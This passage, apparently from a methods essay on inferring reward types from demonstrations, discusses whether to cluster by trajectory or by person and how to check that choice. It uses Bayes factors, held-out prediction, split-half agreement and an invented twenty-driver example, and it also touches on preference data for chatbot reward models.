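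Pooling three trajectories cut the loss by about a third compared with analysing each one alone. A bad clustering was much worse than none, however. With a limit of three types, the method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues often merged different drivers and lost almost nine times as much value as separate analysis. (Choi and Kim attribute this to the method getting stuck in a poor solution.)

The highway drivers had very different rewards, and the differences would have shown in their lane and speed at many steps. This makes D large in the formulas above, so three trajectories give a lot of information about a driver's reward type. The grid world's random rewards could be harder to tell apart.

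Ramponi and colleagues did use names, and they varied the number of trajectories per agent from 5 to 100. Their agents crossed a grid with puddles, and the analyst fixed K at two. One type of agent ignored the puddles. Three agents of the other type avoided them by following the border, but one always set off upwards, one always downwards, and one chose at random. Over 20 runs, their tied method grouped these three agents together despite their different routes, and it clustered agents more accurately than the method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. With 100 trajectories per agent, it took 1.5 seconds instead of 93.

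They also tried to learn a reward from the agent who always went up. The method could not recover the right weights from that agent's trajectories alone, but it did after they added trajectories from the agent who always went down. Recording a second person who wants the same thing but goes about it differently may therefore help more than recording the first person again. Wei and Nguyen treat all observations from a type as draws from the same distribution, so their rates do not account for this benefit.

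The gradient method also needs several trajectories per person because it estimates a matrix for each person, with one entry for every combination of a policy parameter and a reward feature. With 20 policy parameters and three features, the matrix has 60 entries, and estimating all their variances and covariances from 60 or fewer trajectories requires a statistical correction. In a separate test with a single agent on a continuous grid, 30 trajectories were enough to recover the reward weights almost exactly. Ramponi and colleagues also prove an error bound that falls as one over the square root of the number of trajectories, so halving the bound takes four times as many.

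The Twitter study by Ramponi and colleagues shows how few trajectories per person real data can provide. They tracked 14 accounts from November 2018 to January 2019 and modelled each account's decision whether to retweet a post. The accounts that these 14 followed had posted 468,304 tweets, and the researchers assumed that a user saw each one with probability 1%. They cut the resulting records into trajectories of ten tweets, which comes to roughly 33 trajectories per account on average if the 14 accounts had few followed accounts in common.

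With K fixed at three, they obtained these types:

| Type | Accounts | Weight on a tweet's popularity | Weight on the number of recent retweets | Weight on the time since the last retweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The third type favours popular tweets. Its four accounts were a bot, a company and two human resources managers, which makes the grouping look sensible. The second type consists of accounts that followed few others and seldom retweeted. They probably had the shortest records, so the analyst was least certain about their rewards.

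Thirty-three trajectories per account may well be enough to sort these accounts, but 14 accounts are too few to describe Twitter users. Even if the labels were perfect and the accounts were a random sample, a share of 4 in 14 would have a standard error of 12 percentage points. A type that makes up 5% of users would be missing from such a sample about half the time. We also can't learn from the study how many types the data support, because K was an input.

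### One comparison per person

Researchers studying chatbots have reached similar conclusions from data with even fewer observations per person. Developers often show people two responses to a prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward to the answers. The usual model of these answers, Bradley–Terry, is a softmax choice between two options. The site LM Arena ranks chatbots by users' votes. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites a dataset from the site with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user.

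When users are unlabelled and may each supply a single comparison, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, see "no hope to cluster users" and estimate a reward for each cluster. Even the average reward is out of reach in general. They prove that with one comparison per user, every method of choosing a response will in some populations fall short of the best average utility by a factor of at least

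(β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

where β is the inverse temperature and utilities lie between 0 and 1. At β = 5 the factor is about 2.5, so in the worst case people get only 40% of the average utility they could have had. More users would not help.

A second answer from the same person helps separate lasting differences between people from noise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares how often two different people disagree about a question with how often one person gives different answers when asked twice. If everyone answers by tossing a coin, both rates are 50%. If half the people always choose one response and half always the other, different people still disagree 50% of the time, but nobody contradicts themselves. The gap between the two rates therefore measures lasting differences, which anonymous single answers cannot distinguish from noise.

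But the gap does not show how many types there are. In both populations tabulated earlier, two people disagree 50% of the time and one person gives two different answers 42% of the time. An analyst could correctly conclude from pairs of answers that people differ, but could not tell two equal groups from a majority with a strongly opinionated minority.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of answers from the same person for a similar purpose. It proves that anonymous data cannot reveal which response has the highest average reward across types. It then uses the pairs to estimate how much rewards vary across types, and uses this variance to approximately correct the standard training method. In a simulation with three types, the standard method favoured a compromise, while the corrected one moved towards responses with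 a higher average reward.

Questions with more possible answers can also reveal more about each person. Saravanan and colleagues let people abstain, which shows how many have no preference, something a forced choice would hide. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that preferences among three responses are necessary. A full ranking of three responses has six possible outcomes, while a comparison of two responses has two, so by Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher's bound, using rankings should also reduce the number of answers needed from each person.

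An analyst who wants only the average reward can avoid counting types altogether. Aiyer and Shao ask how many times each user must repeat the same comparison before the analyst can rank chatbots by average utility, with no limit on how many kinds of users there are. If p is the probability that a user prefers the first response, the difference in utility is

(1/β) ln[p/(1 − p)] = (1/β) Σₖ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ]/k

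where k runs from 1 to infinity. The probability that a user picks the first response k times in a row is pᵏ, so d repeats are enough to estimate the first d terms. The rest of the series is an error that no number of extra users can remove. At β = 1, Aiyer and Shao's bound on this error is 0.19 with five repeats, 0.02 with ten and 0.0005 with twenty, on a scale where utilities run from 0 to 1.

They prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two chatbots, and that no method can improve on this. One of their methods chooses the number of repeats at random for each user and usually stops early. In simulations it used between 1 and 2.24 repeats on average, although a few users had to answer many more times.

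These results assume that repeated answers are independent. A person who compares the same two responses ten times will probably remember the first answer and repeat it, in which case the later answers add no information. Trajectories have an advantage because a driver who makes ten different trips reveals the same reward through ten different sets of choices.

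## Choosing the unit and checking it on a dataset

The data alone cannot settle whether to label trajectories or people, because the answer depends partly on what the analyst wants to know. This order should work for most datasets:

1. State what the types are for.
2. Check whom the identifiers refer to and how many trajectories each person supplied.
3. Choose a default unit.
4. Set α for that unit.
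5. Fit both models.
6. Compare them with the five checks below.
7. Report the type count along with the choices behind it.

### Before fitting

| What the types are for | Default unit | What K counts |
|---|---|---|
| Describing people | Person | Kinds of people |
| Predicting the next trajectory of someone in the data | Person | Kinds of people |
| Predicting trajectories from an anonymous crowd | Trajectory | Rewards in use |
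| Listing the aims people pursue | Trajectory | Rewards in use |

Prior knowledge of the behaviour can justify departing from these defaults. *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints* (Heck and Davis-Stober, 2018) describes two explanations psychologists give for variation in a person's choices. Either the person has one stable preference and makes errors, or the preference itself fluctuates between occasions. Tying all of a demonstrator's trajectories to one reward type suits the first explanation, while labelling each trajectory separately suits the second.

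If several people may share an identifier, it is better to label each trajectory separately, whatever the purpose. If nearly everyone supplied only one trajectory, the choice of unit hardly matters. Two or three trajectories per demonstrator are enough to justify giving them a shared label, but the split-half check below needs at least four.

An analyst can set α by deciding how many types to expect before seeing the behaviour, then adjusting α until the restaurant process gives that number for N people or for N × m trajectories. Without a firm expectation, the analyst can at least repeat the fit with α halved and doubled.

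### Fitting both models

Constrained clustering is the most likely source of ready-made software for tying. *Semi-supervised Clustering with Two Types of Background Knowledge* (2023) and similar work in that field call a tie a must-link constraint. *Data-Driven Analytics for Benchmarking and Optimizing Retail Store Performance* (2018) uses these constraints to keep all of a car dealer's records in one cluster.

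The analyst should check whether such software counts each tied group once or counts every point in it when estimating a cluster's share. Shental, Bar-Hillel and colleagues, in *Computing Gaussian Mixture Models with EM using Equivalence Constraints*, consider two ways in which tied groups might arise. Either each group is drawn as a unit, or the points are drawn separately and someone later finds out which belong together. The first case matches a person who has a type and then makes several trips, and their algorithm for it counts each group once.

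Vlachos, Korhonen and Ghahramani (2009), in *Unsupervised and Constrained Dirichlet Process Mixture Models for Verb Clustering*, assign linked verbs to a cluster together but count them one at a time, so each verb raises the cluster's count for the next. Applied to people, this prior pushes a tied model towards too few types. It may have done little harm in verb clustering, because the model without constraints found about 38 clusters for 17 known classes, and adding 50 random links reduced this by about four while improving accuracy.

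Each model should be run several times, with some runs starting from one type and others from many. Comparing the two units means little until the runs for each unit agree with one another.

### Twenty invented drivers

An example with invented data illustrates the checks. Twenty drivers make ten trips each, and each trip has ten junctions with a choice between a fast road and a quiet one. A driver following reward A takes the fast road 90% of the time, and a driver following reward B takes it 10% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, every ordinary trip has exactly nine choices of the favoured road.

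Eleven drivers always follow A and seven always follow B. Rosa also always follows A, but her last three trips start from a second depot. The two roads there are alike in every feature, so any reward gives each a probability of 50%. Ivan follows A on odd-numbered trips and B on even-numbered ones.

Both models use α = 1 and a uniform prior, from 0 to 100%, on a new type's rate of choosing the fast road. The figures leave out small spare types.

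With trajectory labels, the model finds the two rewards and correctly splits Ivan's trips five and five. It assigns Rosa's seven ordinary trips to A, but her other three fit both types equally well, so their labels follow the prior. In the most common result, two of the three go to A and one to B, which gives types of 124 and 76 trips. All ten of Rosa's trips share a type in only 24% of sweeps.

Tying puts Rosa firmly in A. It gives Ivan a blended type of his own, so K is three.

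### Check 1: pairs of trajectories from one person

Take every pair of trajectories by the same person and find the share Q in which both have the same type under trajectory-level clustering:

Q = Σᵢ Σₖ nᵢₖ(nᵢₖ − 1) / Σᵢ mᵢ(mᵢ − 1)

Here nᵢₖ is the number of person i's trajectories in type k, and mᵢ is that person's total. Then shuffle the names among the trajectories. The average share over all shuffles is

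Q₀ = Σₖ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / n(n − 1)

where n is the total number of trajectories. The ratio (Q − Q₀)/(1 − Q₀) is 1 if everyone keeps to one type and about 0 if names carry no information about type. A value near 0 is a reason to label trajectories, provided they are informative enough for the labels to mean something. If nearly all trajectories belong to one type, Q₀ is close to 1 and the check reveals little. It is also useless on a tied fit, where Q is always 1.

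The 20 drivers have 900 same-person pairs. The 18 steady drivers contribute 810 matching pairs, Rosa 36 and Ivan 20, so Q = 866/900, or 96%. Q₀ is 53%, and nearly all shuffles would fall within five points of it. The corrected ratio is 0.92, which favours tying. Even with an average this high, one person can be an exception, so it helps to list Q for each person too. Ivan's is 44%, the lowest possible with ten trips and two types.

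*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) uses a similar shuffle to detect medical classifiers that recognise patients instead of diseases. The main drawback there is the amount of computation, but here shuffling the names requires no refitting because the trajectory-level model never used them. Both tests assume the records are interchangeable apart from who produced them. If some drivers start only in the hills and others only in the city, each driver's trips may match one another because of the roads. Shuffling names only among trips with similar starting points removes that effect.

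### Check 2: a Bayes factor for tying

A Bayes factor compares how well two models predicted the data. For tying one person's trajectories, it is

BF = P(all m share a type | data) / P(all m share a type)

with both probabilities taken from the trajectory-level model. The numerator is the share of sweeps in which the person is not split. The denominator is the prior probability derived earlier, 1/m at α = 1.

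This shortcut comes from *Bayesian model selection using encompassing priors* (Klugkist, Kato and Hoijtink, 2005), which shows that when one model is a restricted version of another, the Bayes factor is the restriction's posterior probability under the larger model divided by its prior probability. For example, the prior probability that three averages fall in a particular order is 1/6. If half the posterior draws have that order, the Bayes factor for it is 3.

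For the steady drivers, the ratio is close to its maximum of 10, although spare types would lower it to about 8. At α = 1, the ratio cannot exceed m, because the larger model also allows the trajectories to share a type. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds instead compares tying with an actual split. A posterior probability of 0.9 and a prior of 0.1 give a ratio of 9 but an odds ratio of 81.

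Rosa's ratio is 0.24/0.10, or 2.4. The model splits her in three quarters of sweeps, which is less often than the prior predicted, so this is weak evidence for tying. Ivan's posterior probability is about 10⁻³¹, so a sampler would never visit that outcome and would estimate its probability as zero.

The ratio depends on α. At α = 0.5, the prior probability that ten trajectories share a type is 0.28, and Rosa's ratio falls to 0.8, while Ivan's remains negligible. A ratio between about 1/3 and 3 should therefore count as undecided. The ratio also depends on the reward prior H. A vague H discourages splits, as before, and Klugkist and colleagues warn of the same effect for constraints close to equality.

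### Tying everyone at once

The same method can test whether to tie the whole dataset. The prior probability that the trajectory-level model splits nobody is a sum over all groupings of the people:

P(nobody split) = Σ αᴷ ∏ₖ (m bₖ − 1)! / [α(α + 1)…(α + Nm − 1)]

where bₖ is the number of people in type k. For four people with three trajectories each and α = 1, the denominator is 12!, or 479,001,600. The numerators are:

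| Types, by number of people | Groupings | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 11! | 39,916,800 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 8! × 2! | 322,560 |
| 2 and 2 | 3 | 5! × 5! | 43,200 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 6 | 5! × 2! × 2! | 2,880 |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 1 | 2! × 2! × 2! × 2! | 16 |

They add up to 40,285,456, so the prior probability is 0.084. If the sampler kept each demonstrator's trajectories together in 42% of sweeps, the Bayes factor for tying them would be 5.

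But 99% of that prior probability comes from the first row, in which all four people want the same thing. A tied model that counts people gives that grouping only 25%. The ratio therefore tests a tied model whose prior is the trajectory-level prior conditioned on nobody being split, and few analysts would choose that prior.

Mulder, Wagenmakers and Marsman (2020), in *A Generalization of the Savage-Dickey Density Ratio*, discuss a correction for a closely related shortcut, and the same idea works for groupings. For each sweep in which no demonstrator is split, the analyst divides the grouping's probability under the desired tied prior by its probability under the conditioned prior. The analyst then multiplies the Bayes factor by the average of these ratios.

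The correction can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that in 1% of sweeps the sampler splits nobody's trajectories across types, and that in all of these sweeps the four people have four different types. The uncorrected Bayes factor is 0.01/0.084 = 0.12, or about 8 to 1 against tying. Four separate types have a probability of 1/24 under the prior over people, but only 1 in 2.5 million under the conditioned prior. The ratio of these probabilities is the correction factor, about 105,000. Multiplying by it changes the Bayes factor to roughly 12,500 to 1 in favour of tying.

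With many people, a sampler can seldom estimate the numerator. If it leaves each of 20 people whole in 60% of sweeps, independently, it leaves all 20 whole in one sweep out of 27,000, and a run of 1,000 will probably contain none. Heck and Davis-Stober suggest treating the number of successes as a binomial count. Zero successes in 1,000 independent draws are compatible with a probability of up to 0.3%. The prior probability for 20 people with ten trajectories each is 0.5%, so the uncorrected Bayes factor could be anything from 0 to 0.6. The real uncertainty is even larger because successive sweeps resemble each other.

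They also describe Hoijtink's remedy, which adds the constraints in stages. An analyst could constrain one person's trajectories to share a cluster, estimate how often the next person's trajectories all stay together, constrain those too, and continue through everyone before multiplying the ratios. This takes about 20 runs for 20 people, and the result still needs the correction for the prior. For most datasets, it is easier to test one person at a time and use prediction to judge the dataset as a whole.

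### Check 3: predicting held-out trajectories

Hold out some of each person's trajectories, fit both models to the rest, and compare the log-probabilities they give to what was held out. Under tying, a new trajectory τ from person i has probability

Σₖ P(cᵢ = k | data) p(τ|rₖ)

Under trajectory-level clustering it has probability

[α h(τ) + Σₖ nₖ p(τ|rₖ)] / (α + n)

whoever produced it, where h(τ) is the average over new rewards. Choi and Kim use the same weights when they estimate the reward behind a new trajectory. On the simulated highway, combining it with the earlier data reduced the value lost from 0.41 to about 0.3. Without names, their test could not separate known drivers from new ones.

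For new people, leave out everything they did. A tied model gives the whole record a probability of

[α h(τ₁, …, τₘ) + Σₖ Nₖ ∏ⱼ p(τⱼ|rₖ)] / (α + N)

The trajectory-level model takes the trajectories one at a time, adding each to the counts before predicting the next. In every case, the probabilities should be averaged over sweeps before taking the logarithm.

| Held-out data | Advantage of tying, in nats |
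|---|---|
| One trip by a known A driver | 0.5 |
| One trip by a known B driver | 1.0 |
| One trip by Ivan | −2.7 |
| One trip by a new steady driver | −0.1 |
| Ten trips by a new A driver | 4.4 |
| Ten trips by a new B driver | 9.0 |
| Ten trips by a new driver like Ivan | −35 |

Tying predicts better overall, by about 20 nats when each driver has two held-out trips and about 80 when each driver is left out in turn. A single trip from a new driver hardly distinguishes the models, because it tests only their estimates of how common each type is. Tying also predicts Ivan badly, which the total over all drivers doesn't show. If four of the twenty drivers were like him, tying would do worse than the alternative on new drivers.

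The two tests can favour different models. Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018) show this for models of people's abilities and traits in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models*. They usually prefer the test on new people, because psychologists want to generalise beyond their sample. They also note that users of common Bayesian software often get a score for known people without realising it.

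Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that the held-out data should relate to the training data in the same way that future data will. In a commentary published in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, M. A. Little summarises their concern that a diagnostic model may learn to recognise individual patients, and so appear more accurate than it would be on new patients. A company predicting its own drivers' next trips does not have this problem, because it will know who the drivers are.

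Researchers who fit chatbot rewards to individual users already report both results. *LoRe* (2025) simulated 1,000 users with 45 training examples each and another 1,000 with only nine each, then measured accuracy on new examples from both groups. An analyst of trajectories could copy the test on the second group by giving the model a new person's first few trajectories and having it predict the rest.

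### Check 4: split-half agreement

Divide each person's trajectories into two halves and fit a tied model that treats the halves as separate people. Then count how often the two halves get the same type. Fitting them together avoids having to match types between two separate fits. To correct for chance, compute

(agreement − Σₖ sₖ²) / (1 − Σₖ sₖ²)

where sₖ is type k's share of the halves.

Some disagreement comes from having too little data. If two types are equally common and a demonstrator's reward never changes, the two halves of their trajectories are assigned to the same type with probability (1 − e)² + e², where e = Φ(−√(mD/4)) is the chance of assigning one half to the wrong type. For m = 10 trajectories and D = 0.5, this probability is 77%. Lower agreement suggests that rewards change or that the likelihood fits badly.

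How the trajectories are split also matters. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* found much better agreement between odd and even trials within a session than between sessions, and suggested changes in mood, fatigue or motivation as the reason. So it is worth comparing the first half of the trajectories with the second, as well as odd with even.

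In the invented data, odd and even trips agree for 19 of the 20 drivers, an agreement of 0.89 after correcting for chance. Ivan is the exception, because his odd trips all follow A and his even trips all follow B. His first five and last five trips each contain a mixture, and the model gives them the same blended type in about half of sweeps. If both halves had contained exactly the same mixture of rewards, they would probably have agreed. High agreement shows that a person's average behaviour is stable, but not that the person has one reward.

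A type label cannot show how large a disagreement is, so the analyst should compare the reward weights too. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* divides each person's parameters into a part that stays the same across sessions and a part that changes. For two halves and one reward weight, this means

wᵢ₁ = μ₁ + aᵢ − dᵢ and wᵢ₂ = μ₂ + aᵢ + dᵢ

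where μ₁ and μ₂ are the group averages, aᵢ is the stable part and dᵢ the changing part. If dᵢ is tiny, two halves with different labels may simply lie on either side of an arbitrary boundary. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* correlates parameters between the first and second halves of a task. It found correlations of 0.61 to 0.85 and calls anything above 0.6 good, a convention for correlations that need not carry over to type labels.

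### Check 5: matched start states

The trajectory-level model may split a person between two types because different starting points revealed different parts of one reward. One way to test for this is to refit the model using only trajectories from starting points that occur in both of the person's types. If the split remains, the person's aim probably changed. If it disappears, the different starting points may have caused it, or there may be too few trajectories left to detect it. Refitting on random subsets of the same size helps distinguish these two explanations.

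All of Ivan's trips start from the first depot, and the split survives. Rosa's disappears when only trips from the first depot remain, but none of the trips from the second depot are left to contradict it. A further calculation is useful in such cases. Let a and b be the two sets of trajectories, and compute

S = ∫ H(r) p(a|r) p(b|r) dr / [h(a) h(b)]

This is the Bayes factor for one shared reward over two separate ones. Its estimate is the average of p(b|r) over rewards drawn from the posterior given a, divided by h(b).

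| Trips compared | ln S |
|---|---|
| A steady driver's odd and even trips | 1.9 |
| Rosa's trips from the two depots | 0 |
| Ivan's odd and even trips | −34 |

A value near 0 means the two sets share no useful information about the reward, as in Rosa's case. Further analysis of these trips would not help, but the analyst could record her on a route from the second depot where she has to choose between fast and quiet roads.

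Because behaviour overlapped in their grid worlds, Katupilla and Lakshminath recommend placing the objects deliberately instead of at random. With real people, choosing the starting points serves the same purpose.

### Acting on the results

| Results | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| High pair ratio, and tying predicts better | People keep to one reward | Tie |
| One person split, with BF undecided and ln S near 0 | Partial coverage | Tie, and record better trajectories if possible |
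| One person split, with BF near 0 and a split that survives matching | The person changes aims | Give that person a mix of types |
| Pair ratio near 0 although trajectories are informative | Aims depend on the occasion | Label trajectories |
| Odd and even halves agree, first and second halves do not | Aims change over time | Use a model with periods |

Tying is a good default for the 20 drivers, with Ivan as the one clear exception. The hierarchical Dirichlet process described earlier lets Ivan have his own mix of reward types while keeping the other drivers' assignments steady. A simpler option is to tie everyone else and label each of Ivan's trips separately, but the analyst should disclose that they made this choice after seeing the data.

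### What a published type count should state

A bare statement that "the data contain three types" could refer to people or to trips. A reader needs to know:

- the unit, and what one identifier stands for
- the number of people, the range of trajectories per person and their length
- whom the analyst excluded
- the features, β, H and α, with the expected type count before seeing the behaviour
- the posterior probabilities of different values of K, and each type's size in both people and trajectories
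- the number of runs and sweeps, and whether runs with different starts agreed
- the type count with the other unit
- how many people the trajectory-level model split, and how many the prior predicted
- prediction results for known and new people.

Excluding users from a dataset can change whom the inferred types describe. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) removed users with fewer than 50 annotations from one of its datasets, which left 40 people with about 3,750 labelled pairs each. Types inferred from that group would describe unusually prolific annotators.

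Researchers should also state which kind of uncertainty they are reporting. Choi and Kim give a standard error for the average number of types on the highway task, which describes how the method performs over repeated simulations. Someone with a single real dataset needs the posterior probabilities of two, three or four types.

A summary for the invented data might be: "We recorded 20 drivers on ten trips each. When we labelled each trip separately, we found two reward types, with 124 and 76 trips. Eighteen drivers kept to one type. One alternated between the two, and another had three trips that fit both about equally well. When we assigned each driver a single type, we found three types, and the third was a blend that described only the alternating driver."
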